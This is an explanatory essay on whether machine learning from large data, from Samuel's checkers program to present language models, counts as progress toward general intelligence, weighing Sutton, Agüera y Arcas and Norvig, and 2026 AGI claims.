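# Does learning from large data without hand-written rules count as progress toward general intelligence?

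## What machine learning set out to do, and what would count as progress

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a computer system learns to do a task from examples, or from rewards for its results, rather than following instructions that a person wrote for that task. The field dates from the 1950s. Its best-known products today are large language models, which learn by predicting text across a very large body of human writing. They can translate, write software and prove theorems, although nobody programmed them for each task.

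Some researchers see learning from large data without hand-written rules as progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the range of a human mind. Others think that a model trained this way mostly covers what people had already written down, and that wide coverage is different from intelligence. The disagreement is partly about facts, but a good part of it is about words, because people use both "general intelligence" and "progress" in several senses.

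### The child machine and the checkers player

The idea of teaching a machine is older than the name "machine learning". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation, and then estimated how much work it would take to write such a program by hand. He guessed that a good player would need about 10⁹ binary digits of storage, and he produced about a thousand digits of program a day. Sixty people working at that pace for fifty years would write about 1.1 billion digits (60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50). The job was therefore feasible if none of their work had to be discarded, but Turing wanted a faster method.

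Turing suggested programming the mind of a child and then educating it. He supposed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so there would be little to program. The experimenter would build one child machine, see how well it learned, alter it and try again, much as evolution does but with judgement in place of natural selection. Teaching would include rewards and punishments, but Turing thought they carry too little information to be enough on their own. A pupil who had to discover a poem through yeses and noes would take a very long time, so the teacher would also need another channel, such as a language.

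Turing thought opinions could reasonably differ on whether the machine should start as a blank notebook, and he allowed that one might build in a complete system of logical inference. He assumed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child, and he expected the teacher to know little about what went on inside it.

Arthur Samuel of IBM gave the field its name in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). He wanted computers to learn from experience because programmers had to spell out every method in exact detail, which was slow and expensive. He expected such learning to remove the need for "much of this detailed programming effort".

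Samuel's checkers program looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached with a weighted sum of features such as control of the centre. It chose its move assuming the opponent would always pick the reply worst for the program. Samuel tried two ways of making it improve.

- **Rote learning.** The program stored the positions it met, with their scores, and looked them up in later games. Each stored score already rested on some looking ahead, so reusing it made the search deeper at no extra cost. With about 53,000 positions on tape the program opened well and recognized most won and lost endings, but its middle game had hardly improved. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice.
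- **Learning by generalization.** Here the program kept only the weights of its scoring formula, which used 16 features at a time from a list of 38. After each move it adjusted the weights so that its immediate score for a position would come closer to the score it got by looking ahead. It practised against a copy of itself whose weights stayed fixed for the length of a game. After 28 games it played a good middle game and weak openings, and it still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner.

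People now argue about whether language models store cases or generalize from them. Research in 1959 had already measured this difference between two versions of a checkers program.

Many writers credit Samuel with defining machine learning as the study of how computers can learn "without being explicitly programmed". *Scientists in silico?* (2017), for example, attributes those words to him in its account of the checkers paper, but the checkers paper does not contain them. Koza (1994), in *Genetic programming as a means for programming computers by natural selection*, asked how computers could learn to solve problems without explicit programming, and described the question only as "attributed to" Samuel in the 1950s. In a later tutorial, Koza dated the question to 1959. A biographical page, *Arthur Lee Samuel*, treats the line as a paraphrase.

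The paraphrase overstates Samuel's aim. He hoped to eliminate much of the programming, not all of it, and he himself still wrote the rules of the game, the list of features, the value of a piece advantage and a mechanism that pushed the program to finish games it was winning. He showed that a program could learn to play better than its author after eight or ten hours of machine time.

Samuel also saw that less programming and more generality are separate goals. He wrote that a randomly connected network, trained by reward and punishment, ought to lead to general-purpose learning machines, but the networks that anyone could then build were tiny compared with an animal's nervous system. He chose instead to design a program to learn one particular kind of thing. Such a program would work right away but require "reprogramming for each new application".

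The standard textbook definition came later, from Tom Mitchell (1997), in *Machine Learning*. A program learns from experience E, with respect to a class of tasks T and a performance measure P, if its performance at the tasks in T, as measured by P, improves with E. For a checkers program, T is playing checkers, P might be the share of games won, and E might be games against itself. Anyone can check whether a program meets this definition, which is its great merit. It is also a modest one. T may contain one task or a million, and E may be as large as you like. A program that needs a billion games to get slightly better at checkers learns, in Mitchell's sense, just as a child does who picks the game up in an afternoon. (François Chollet's definition of intelligence, by contrast, turns on how much skill a system gains from a given amount of experience.)

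### Writing the rules down

For decades much of AI took the other road. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, in *Deep Learning for AI*, contrast a logic-inspired tradition, in which people design both the symbols that hold the knowledge and the rules for reasoning with them, with a brain-inspired one, in which people design a rule for changing the connections in a network and the network learns the rest. (People design something in both.)

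Expert systems were the main practical product of the logical tradition, and by 1980 they dominated the field. An expert system holds a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, had several hundred rules for diagnosing bacterial infections and choosing antibiotics. For example, if an organism had a certain shape, stain and growth pattern, the program treated this as evidence, of a stated strength, that the organism belonged to a certain group. To build such a system, an engineer interviewed specialists, turned their answers into rules, ran the rules on real cases and went back to the specialists with the mistakes. One advantage was that a doctor could read the rules behind a conclusion and correct the faulty one.

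Getting the knowledge out of people was difficult. A good diagnostician often recognizes a disease without being able to say how, and Edward Feigenbaum, a founder of the approach, called this problem its bottleneck. Samuel had already run into it with checkers, where he could not program some of the concepts that experts seemed to use because he could not define them. A system for infections also has no rules for anything else, including the background knowledge that a doctor brings to every case.

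Cyc was the most ambitious attempt to solve that last problem. Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 to write down common sense, meaning facts too obvious for any encyclopedia, such as that a person cannot be in two places at once. Over the following decades his staff entered millions of statements in a formal language and wrote programs to draw inferences from them. Lenat hoped that Cyc would eventually know enough to learn the rest by reading. It found some commercial uses but never reached that point. Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* draws on the contrast between projects like Cyc and systems that learn, and favours general methods that exploit computation over built-in human knowledge.

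### How a present-day model is made

A language model is a neural network, which is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. The weights determine the formula's output for a given input, and the model's developers set them in stages.

The first and largest stage is pretraining. Software cuts a huge collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position in the text the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next, and the training program compares this with the token that actually does. The error, or loss, at that position is

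−log p(next token)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. With natural logarithms, a model that gave the right token a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1. At 0.5 the loss is about 0.7, and at 0.01 it is about 4.6, so confident mistakes are expensive. The training program averages the loss over a batch of text, calculates for each weight which small change would reduce that average, changes all the weights slightly and moves on to the next batch. It does this over trillions of tokens. The average never falls to zero, because text is not wholly predictable.

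Nobody has to label anything, because the answers are already in the text. This partly addresses Turing's complaint about rewards. Bengio and colleagues also point out that a label that picks one of N categories conveys at most log₂ N bits (about 10 bits for a thousand categories), and a reward also conveys only a few, whereas raw sound, images and video carry a great deal of information about the structure of the world. Training a model to fill in missing parts of the data uses that information.

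The formula also doesn't distinguish between memorizing an answer and learning how to work it out, a difference that divides the two camps. Suppose the text contains "37 + 48 = 85". A model can lower its loss on the last token either by storing that sum or by learning to add. If both give 85 the same probability, the loss is the same. To find out which the model has done, we have to test it on sums that were not in the text.

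After pretraining, a model continues text, and may well follow a question with more questions. Post-training teaches it to answer. Developers train it further on chosen examples of good replies and on human judgements about which of two replies is better. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the system learns from rewards for the outcomes of its own actions. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a piece of software many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. Turing also proposed training a machine with rewards, but here the model has already learned from a large body of text.

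After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed. A user can still teach the model by putting instructions, examples or corrections into its input, which researchers call in-context learning. But the lesson lasts only as long as it remains in the input, unless the software around the model saves notes and supplies them again later. Unlike Samuel's program, which changed its weights after a move in the middle of a game, most current models don't change theirs while people are using them.

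### Three meanings of general intelligence

In September 2026 OpenAI said that AGI might have arrived, or be about to arrive, with its new model Astra. Musser pointed out in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that AGI had arrived several years earlier by some older definitions, and that by others AI systems still lack essential faculties. Separating breadth, level and the ability to learn clears up much of the confusion.

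Breadth is the range of tasks a system can do at all, and level is how well it does them. Musser illustrates the difference with a pocket calculator, which is superhuman at a narrow range of tasks, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate.

The best-known scheme that keeps these two apart is "Levels of AGI", which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023. It defines performance as the depth of a system's abilities compared with human performance on a task, and generality as the range of tasks on which the system reaches a target level, in the wording that *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), set out the thresholds for general systems:

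| Level | Performance across most tasks |
|---|---|
| 2, Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3, Expert | 90th percentile |
| 4, Virtuoso | 99th percentile |
| 5, Superhuman | above all humans |

Level 1, "Emerging", is below these. The same levels apply to narrow systems. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, counts as "Virtuoso Narrow AI", while the general systems of about 2024 reached only "Emerging AGI". That rating is two years old, so it is weak evidence about current models. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains that autonomy is a separate scale, because people may not let a system work unsupervised even if it can do the job.

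One weakness of the scheme is that it grades level finely but classes breadth only as "narrow" or "general". According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this binary choice and proposed five grades of generality instead. This seems right to the extent that most systems of interest fall between a calculator and a person in breadth.

The ability to learn new tasks is harder to classify, though it was part of the idea of AGI from early on. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recount that Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested the term in 2001 for a book whose definition required systems to "learn to solve new problems that they didn't know about" when their makers built them. "Levels of AGI" keeps this requirement under breadth. Its table, as reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System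 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), describes a general system as one that handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive tasks like learning new skills". Burnell and colleagues also make learning one of ten faculties to test, which include memory, reasoning and perception.

Learning may be one item on the list, or it may be what the list was supposed to measure. Suppose two systems have identical scores on a thousand tasks, but one learned each task from a large body of examples and the other from a page of instructions. They are equal in breadth and level, yet they could perform very differently on a task that is new to both. A test can reveal this difference only if its tasks really are new. This is one reason Burnell and colleagues want private test questions, since a system that has already seen the solutions can score well without general ability.

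### Three meanings of progress

"Progress" also has two meanings. The first is progress toward machine learning's original aim, which happens when systems learn to do work for which people used to write rules. We can judge this by comparing them with Cyc and MYCIN and by looking at how much human labour remains. The second is gaining abilities that a general intelligence would have, in any of the three meanings of that term. How a system gains them doesn't matter, so a hand-written program could also make this kind of progress.

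In the most demanding sense, progress means being on a path that leads to general intelligence. This is a prediction that more of the same methods, perhaps with some additions, would eventually get there rather than stall and force researchers to start again with something else. Present abilities are evidence about this prediction but cannot settle it, since methods that will eventually stall may also produce impressive results for years.

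AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo, shows that a program can very clearly achieve Samuel's aim without any advance in breadth. The original AlphaGo had learned partly from records of human games, while AlphaGo Zero had only the rules and games against itself. *Scientists in silico?* reports that within three days it could win 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. However, it could not play chess unless a person reprogrammed it.

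It was impossible to tell from the Go results whether the method could lead to anything more general. Some weeks later, DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which used nearly the same method to master chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go. This was evidence that the method was general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the one that played chess could not play Go. A pretrained language model, by contrast, uses a single set of weights for all its tasks.

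## The view that one learner with many abilities is progress

People who count language models as progress toward general intelligence tend to start from that single set of weights. Samuel's program played checkers and MYCIN diagnosed infections, and neither could attempt the other's job. A language model can attempt both, although nobody wrote it a rule for either. Spelled out as an argument, the case goes roughly like this:

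1. A central obstacle to general intelligence was that nobody can write down all the rules a general system would need.
2. Training on one objective, predicting the next piece of text, gives a model many abilities for which nobody wrote rules.
3. These abilities extend to tasks for which nobody trained the model one by one.
4. Therefore a central obstacle to general intelligence has fallen, and that is progress toward it.

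This view starts from an idea of Turing's that still motivates people who build these systems. A programmer can only program a solution he already understands, but a machine that learns might get past that limit. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalls reading Turing's 1950 paper when he was first learning to program. His professors at Harvard later showed him the state of the art in language processing, which was largely hard-coded grammar, and he decided it would never scale to AGI.

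### Why predicting text trains many tasks at once

It is not obvious why guessing the next word should teach a machine to add. The reason is that text is full of places where a good guess takes some other skill. Here are three sentences in which the last word is the one to predict:

- Three boxes of a dozen eggs, less the four that broke, makes *thirty-two*.
- The sign said "fermé le lundi", which means that the shop is closed on *Monday*.
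- Anna put the key in the teapot and went out, Tom moved it to the drawer, and when Anna came back for it she looked first in the *teapot*.

In the egg example, a model that has learned only how English sentences usually go can predict that a number comes next. It might spread its probability over ten or so plausible numbers and give the right one 0.1. Its loss on that word is −ln 0.1, or 2.30 nats (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). A model that can multiply 3 by 12 and subtract 4 might give "thirty-two" a probability of 0.9, for a loss of −ln 0.9, or 0.105 nats, so doing the arithmetic lowers the loss by about 2.2 nats.

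A model can similarly reduce its prediction error on the shop sign if it knows which day "lundi" is, rather than only that a day of the week must follow. For the last sentence it has to keep track of what Anna knows, because a model that favours the most recently mentioned hiding place will wrongly predict the drawer. The formula is the same each time, and nobody tells the training program that one sentence is arithmetic and another is French.

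These savings are tiny once the training program averages them over a whole corpus. If one word in a thousand depended on this sort of arithmetic, learning to do it would lower the average loss by about 0.002 nats, while grammar helps at almost every position. So we should expect a model to pick up grammar early, and arithmetic late or not at all unless it is large and sees a lot of text. (It could also save the 2.2 nats by having stored that particular sum.)

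Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, put the idea in terms of probabilities. A system for a single task has to estimate p(output | input), the probability of each output given the input. A general system has to estimate

p(output | input, task)

since the same French sentence might need a translation or a summary. Engineers had often handled this by building separate parts into the system for separate tasks. But language can state the task as well, so a translation exercise can be one run of text: the words "translate to french", then an English passage, then its French version. A model that predicted every part of such sequences as well as possible would also predict the French part as well as possible, and that is the translation task.

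This result applies to a perfect predictor. Radford and colleagues noted that the practical question was whether training could get anywhere near perfect prediction. In their preliminary experiments, large models did learn several tasks this way, but much more slowly than from labelled examples.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

The model in that 2019 paper was OpenAI's GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion weights. The researchers trained it on web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to, including only links with at least three points from other users. This came to about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. They then tried the model on standard tests without training it for any of them.

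| Task | What the researchers put in the input | GPT-2's score | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | The passage, the conversation so far and "A:" | 55 | Humans, 89 |
| French to English | Some example pairs, then a sentence | 11.5 | Best system without paired translations, 33.5 |
| English to French | Some example pairs, then a sentence | 5 | Slightly worse than swapping words one by one |
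| Factual questions | Some example questions and answers, then a question | 4.1% correct | Systems that search documents, 30 to 50% |
| Summaries of news | The article, then "TL;DR:" | 21.4 | Three random sentences from the article, 21.0 |

(Except for the factual questions, the scores measure overlap with human answers, on scales that run to 100.)

Most of these scores are very poor, and Radford and colleagues called the results far from usable in practice. They are interesting because the model could do the tasks at all. On questions about a passage, it matched or beat three of four comparison systems that had learned from more than 127,000 question-and-answer pairs, though it used crude shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with any name from the passage. On summaries, removing "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") from the prompt cut the score by 6.4 points,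 so a few characters of ordinary text were enough to steer the model toward a task.

The researchers had not trained GPT-2 to translate, and they were surprised that it could, because they had deliberately removed non-English pages from its training data. When they searched the remaining text, they found about 10 megabytes of French, or one part in 4,000. It included examples of people translating French into English, such as an article that quoted a politician in French and then explained in English what he had said.

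The next model, GPT-3, had 175 billion weights. The usual practice was to pretrain a model and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on thousands or even hundreds of thousands of labelled examples of a task. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, wanted to remove the need to assemble a dataset for every new task. People can usually manage a new language task after one instruction or a couple of examples.

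Brown and colleagues therefore kept the model's weights fixed and specified the task in the input. They gave GPT-3 only an instruction ("zero-shot"), an instruction and one worked example ("one-shot"), or as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100 ("few-shot"). On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3%, 68.0% and 71.2% respectively, and the last score matched or beat the best fine-tuned models that also had to answer from memory. On the passage questions where GPT-2 had scored 55, GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no examples and 85.0 with several. The benefit from examples also tended to grow with the size of the model, which suggests that larger models make better use of the information in their input.

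This was in-context learning, and GPT-2 had already done some of it when given example translations. Brown and colleagues tested it systematically, including on tasks that the training text was unlikely to contain directly, such as unscrambling the letters of words, three-digit arithmetic and using an invented word in a sentence after seeing one definition. GPT-3 showed some skill at these, but it did poorly on some reading tests and at judging whether one statement follows from another.

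In-context learning may extend the range of possible tasks from those people have demonstrated on the web to any that a user can describe. Brown and colleagues explicitly left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognizes one from its training, and they defined their terms to cover both.

### Sutton's argument from history

GPT-2 and GPT-3 are two models from one company. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes a broader argument for the approach. Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, claims that general methods that exploit computation have always ended up outperforming methods that build in human knowledge. He attributes this to the falling price of computation. Available computing power hardly changes within a single research project, so researchers naturally try to improve a system by adding human knowledge. Over a somewhat longer period,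 computing power grows enormously and the built-in knowledge becomes a hindrance. He gives four cases.

- **Chess.** The program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to capture human understanding of the game, and they dismissed the winner as brute force.
- **Go.** Researchers spent years using knowledge of the game to avoid search. Twenty years after chess, large-scale search won here too, along with learning from self-play.
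- **Speech recognition.** In a competition in the 1970s, some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Statistical models that did much more computation beat them, and deep learning later did better still with even less human knowledge.
- **Vision.** Early systems looked for edges and simple solid shapes that researchers had specified. Modern networks build in little more than convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector all over an image, and they perform much better.

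Sutton chose these cases in hindsight, and he doesn't count methods that used a great deal of computation and failed. He says himself that learning played little part in the 1997 chess program, so chess is evidence for the value of computation but hardly for learning from data. Each case also concerns one narrow kind of task.

Still, the essay gives a reason to expect improvement to continue, which no single model's test scores can do. The pattern also seems to recur. Brockman says in the Stratechery interview that OpenAI's staff had painstakingly written "skills", instructions that show its models how things should be done at the company, and that a number of these now make Astra perform worse. He gives no figures and is promoting a product, but Sutton would have predicted this result.

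One passage in the essay is awkward for anyone citing Sutton to defend language models. He says that we should build systems that can discover as we do, rather than systems "which contain what we have discovered". He means knowledge that programmers build in by hand, but a model that has learned from most of what people have published also contains much of what we have discovered.

### "The most important parts" of AGI

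Some researchers go further and hold that general intelligence has already arrived. In 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that models such as ChatGPT and Claude had achieved the most important parts of it. They compared these models to ENIAC, a 1945 machine that was slow and unreliable by later standards but was the first true general-purpose electronic computer.

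They found the models general in five respects: the topics they cover, the tasks they do, the kinds of data they can handle, the languages they know, and their ability to take on a task from instructions. The last of these does most of the work in the argument. A system that engineers have trained on a hundred tasks is still narrow, they say, because it stays within the tasks that the engineers thought of. In-context learning lets a user pose one that nobody thought of. Their example is to define "equiantonyms" as opposites with the same number of letters and then ask for some. ("Love" and "hate" would do.)

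They limit the claim to information tasks that people can do, that can be posed and answered in language, and on which performance can be measured. They also grant that a model that passes a law exam isn't a qualified lawyer, since developers may have tuned its training to that type of question.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig distinguish two kinds of critics. Some think a system is not a general intelligence, however well it performs, unless it is built in a particular way, for instance with explicit symbols and logic. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reject this, arguing that if a system passes the test and we still doubt it, we should improve the test. Other critics predict that the method will not work, and the answer to them is a system that works. This reply seems fair, but it depends entirely on good tests, meaning ones with questions that a model could not answer from memory.

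Agüera y Arcas has since made a stronger claim, telling Musser in September 2026 that language is an "AGI-complete" task. The phrase is modeled on a term from computer science, where a problem is complete for a class of problems if a method for solving it would also solve all the others. On this view, mastering language brings broader abilities, because predicting words requires so much knowledge of the world. He accepts that this isn't true of people, who can lose language through brain damage and still play chess or compose music, but he sees no clean separation between linguistic ability and reasoning in the models.

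In computer science, the claim that a problem is complete needs a proof, and nobody has proved it for language. The sentences about the eggs, the sign and the teapot make the claim plausible for tasks that leave plenty of traces in writing, but not for tasks such as catching a ball. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026), which Agüera y Arcas co-wrote in the same month, has a rather different emphasis. It suggests that AGI may arrive through societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. He can hold both views if "AGI" means breadth in one place and a high level of performance in the other.

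### The inference from behaviour

In a *Nature* commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, four researchers in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science concluded that current language models have general intelligence if individual humans do (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026).

The argument is what philosophers call an inference to the best explanation. We watch what other people do, talk to them and see what problems they can solve, and we conclude that they are intelligent because nothing else explains their behavior as well. We do this without looking inside their heads to check that they understand. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes a passage in which Chen and colleagues call for the same standard for machines, under which no single test is decisive but evidence accumulates.

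Johnson, in the University of California's account of the commentary, describes how they sort this evidence into three tiers:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, of which very few people are capable.

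They judged in February 2026 that the leading models met the first two. They do not require the third, since almost no human would meet it, nor do they require perfection, mastery of every task or a humanlike design.

Chen and colleagues reply to several objections about learning from data. One is that the models are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training data and so must fail on truly new problems. The olympiad medals count against this prediction, because olympiads set new problems each year. Another objection is that models have no internal picture of the world. Chen and colleagues answer that to have such a picture, a system needs only to correctly predict what would happen in an altered situation. This definition makes the objection testable, though a critic may well feel that it leaves out what they were asking about.

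Their reply to the objection about data, that children learn concepts from a few examples while language models need vast numbers, is weaker. They say that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a year. That is true of their chess, but if both had to learn an unfamiliar game, most of us would bet on the quick learner. The reply works if general intelligence is a matter of level and breadth, but not if it is mainly the ability to learn. Joscha Bach, an AI researcher whom Musser also interviewed, thinks that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the entire internet.

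In the comments at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin attacked the inference from intelligent-seeming behaviour to intelligence. He pointed out that a large enough look-up table could in principle produce the right reply to anything a person typed, and nobody would call the table intelligent. So the same behaviour can deserve different explanations when we know it has different sources. When a person answers well, it matters that we know she used a human brain and didn't have a phone.

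People often object that such a look-up table would not fit in the universe. Maudlin thinks this is irrelevant, because he is showing only that good output does not guarantee intelligence. But an inference to the best explanation does not need a guarantee. It depends on how plausible the rival explanations are. Samuel's rote-learning checkers program was in fact a small look-up table, and it played openings well. Having already seen the answer is a serious rival explanation for the success of a model trained on much of the internet, though it seldom is for a person's. The better the tests rule this out, the stronger the inference that the model is intelligent.

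### Two announcements in September 2026

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that Brockman told journalists "I think we're there" and left it to readers to decide. In the Stratechery interview he was vaguer about the date, calling AGI a "blurry thing" and saying that the previous model, Astra or the next one might cross most people's threshold.

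Three days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that Nvidia made the chips OpenAI used to train Astra and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. It was Huang's second such declaration of the year, according to TechSpot (2026). In the first, he had pointed to the popularity of AI agents.

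Neither man named a test, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) finds no definition or threshold in either statement. It adds that no generally accepted test for AGI exists. The Next Web disagrees in part, saying that Brockman was using OpenAI's own definition, systems that are generally smarter than humans. But Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, quotes a different definition from OpenAI's charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet either definition without being good at learning anything new. The announcements show that two well-placed and financially interested people are impressed with Astra, but add little to the argument beyond the test results that OpenAI published with the model.

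### Which premise carries the weight

Few people on either side think anyone could write all the rules, and the history of Cyc makes that idea hard to defend. The premise about a single training objective is also well supported. GPT-2 and GPT-3 are cleaner evidence for it than today's much better models, whose abilities come partly from post-training on chosen examples and rewards.

The remaining premise, that abilities extend to tasks for which nobody trained the model, is ambiguous. It may mean that no engineer picked the task and collected examples of it, or that the training data contained no examples. GPT-2's translation fits only the first, weaker reading, because its training data contained French even though the researchers had tried to remove it.

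On the weaker reading, the premise is plainly true, and the argument succeeds for one meaning of progress. The aim of machine learning was to get work from computers without a person specifying how to do each job, and pretraining does this for a huge range of jobs at once. Pretraining is also an advance in breadth, unlike AlphaGo Zero. Someone who thinks the models only cover what people have written down can accept all of this.

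On the stronger reading, the premise would also show an advance in the ability to handle the unfamiliar. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig need this reading to support their claim that a model can do whatever a user can describe. GPT-3's invented words were early, modest evidence of such an advance, and there is now much more. In September 2026, for instance, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society noted at the time that the proof was still subject to independent scrutiny. It also pointed out that a single system may not be able to do everything that several can do between them, which matters for an argument about one learner.

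Neither reading shows that the path leads to general intelligence. Removing one central obstacle may leave others, so the argument also needs the premise that no remaining obstacle is as large, or that more data and computation will overcome any that are. *Turing cycles* (2026) makes a related criticism of Chen and colleagues, that they move from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as though the two were the same. Evidence that a system shows some general intelligence now does not establish that it, or its successors, will meet every standard people set for AGI. The best support for the missing premise is the record that Sutton assembled, but he has since come to doubt that language models are on the right path.

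## The view that learning from text is only part of the way

Sutton explained his doubts in a September 2025 interview, which Dwarkesh Patel published as *Richard Sutton*. Language models learn from what people have written, but Sutton thinks an intelligent system has to learn mainly by acting and seeing what happens. He does not object to learning itself, and he said that the skill of neural networks with language had surprised and impressed him.

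Many AI researchers hold a milder version of this view, in which general intelligence has several components and pretraining on text supplies only some of them. People who hold either version can agree that language models are a great advance in breadth, but doubt that more text and bigger models would supply the rest.

### Predicting people and predicting the world

Sutton told Patel that language models learn to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. If you ask a model whether the ice on a lake will hold a truck, its answer comes from what people have written about ice. The kind of learner Sutton wants would predict whether the ice will hold, see what happens and correct itself. Patel replied that a system can hardly predict trillions of words about the world without forming some picture of it. Sutton answered that a model can mimic people who understand the world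 without understanding it.

Sutton also thinks language models lack goals. He follows John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, in defining intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. In his view, predicting the next word isn't a goal, because the prediction doesn't influence which word comes. Without a goal, he says, there is no right thing to say, so there is no standard for judging whether the model's knowledge is correct. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that leads to reward, so the system has a way to check its beliefs.

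Sutton's objection seems too strong as a description of pretraining. The word that actually comes next is a good check on the model's prediction, and the weights change when the prediction is wrong. Sutton answers that the next word is what the model itself should output, whereas he wants predictions of how the world will respond. But a model trained on a transcript learns to predict both one speaker's remark and the other's reply. His objection describes a model in use much better, because its weights stay the same even when a user's reply differs from what it predicted.

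Sutton's alternative is an agent with four parts:

- a policy, which chooses actions
- a value function, which estimates how well things are going
- perception, which works out what situation the agent is in
- a model of the world, which predicts what each action would lead to.

The value function deals with goals that take years to reach. Patel asked how an agent could learn to run something like a start-up, which might pay off only after ten years. Sutton's answer was temporal difference learning, in which the agent learns from changes in its own forecast. The error at each step is

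δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

where V(s) is the forecast before the step, V(s′) is the forecast after it and r is any reward received on the way. If a chess program puts its chance of winning at 0.5, captures a knight and now puts it at 0.7, then δ is 0.2, and the program becomes more likely to make that kind of capture again. Samuel's checkers program adjusted its scoring formula in much the same way.

Reward is a small part of what such an agent learns from. It builds its model of the world from everything it sees and hears, which partly answers Turing's worry that rewards carry too little information.

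### The big world hypothesis

Patel pointed out that a new employee becomes useful by picking up what the clients like and how the company works. Sutton said that nobody could have taught the employee all this in advance, because the world is too big. He and Khurram Javed, his former student, call this idea the big world hypothesis. They have since founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning, so they now have a financial interest in the idea as well. Their explanation in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview from 2026, goes in steps:

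1. The world is vastly more complex than any agent in it. One reason is that it contains other agents. The two largest AI systems in the world could not hold complete models of each other, since each is as complex as the other.
2. An agent's model of the world therefore has to be an approximation, and a severe one.
3. A limited model does best when it fits the part of the world the agent is in, at the expense of other parts.
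4. The agent will keep running into parts that nobody prepared it for, and things it has relied on will change.
5. So it has to keep learning.

Javed gives the example of people who lose proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years some learn to walk again by watching their feet. Their brains stop relying on something that had been true for decades and learn to use sight instead.

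*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) formulates the hypothesis mathematically. Researchers usually describe an agent and its environment as separate things, so one can always imagine an agent big enough to master the environment. The paper instead makes the agent part of the environment. It illustrates this with Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. The grid can carry out any computation, so one could in principle build an agent out of a finite patch of cells, and the grid would always extend beyond that patch, however large it was.

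They then defined "interactivity", which is high when an agent's future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past experience. In their experiments, they measured it as how much continued learning reduces an agent's prediction errors, compared with an agent that has stopped learning. Deep nonlinear networks, the broad family that includes language models, struggled to sustain interactivity, while simpler linear networks improved with size. The work shows that the hypothesis is coherent and that it still applies to larger agents. But a measure of the benefit from continued learning will favour agents that continue to learn, and the experiments leave open how much a model loses in practice when its weights stop changing.

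The first three steps of the argument are hard to dispute. The problem is the word "learning" in the last one. A courier who can carry only one page of a city atlas should carry the page for the district she is in, and change it when she moves on. This satisfies the first four steps, but she hasn't learned anything, because someone else drew all the pages. A language model that looks up documents, or reads notes from last week, is rather like her. It will manage until it needs information that nobody has written down.

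When Sequoia's hosts suggested that assistants already learn in context and keep memories of their users, Sutton replied that "their weights never change". But *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) had defined reinforcement learning more broadly, with a footnote saying that adaptation may happen by any means, including in context. By that definition, present models do some of what Sutton asks for. For example, ARC Prize found in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra needed fewer actions than a human baseline in unfamiliar games.

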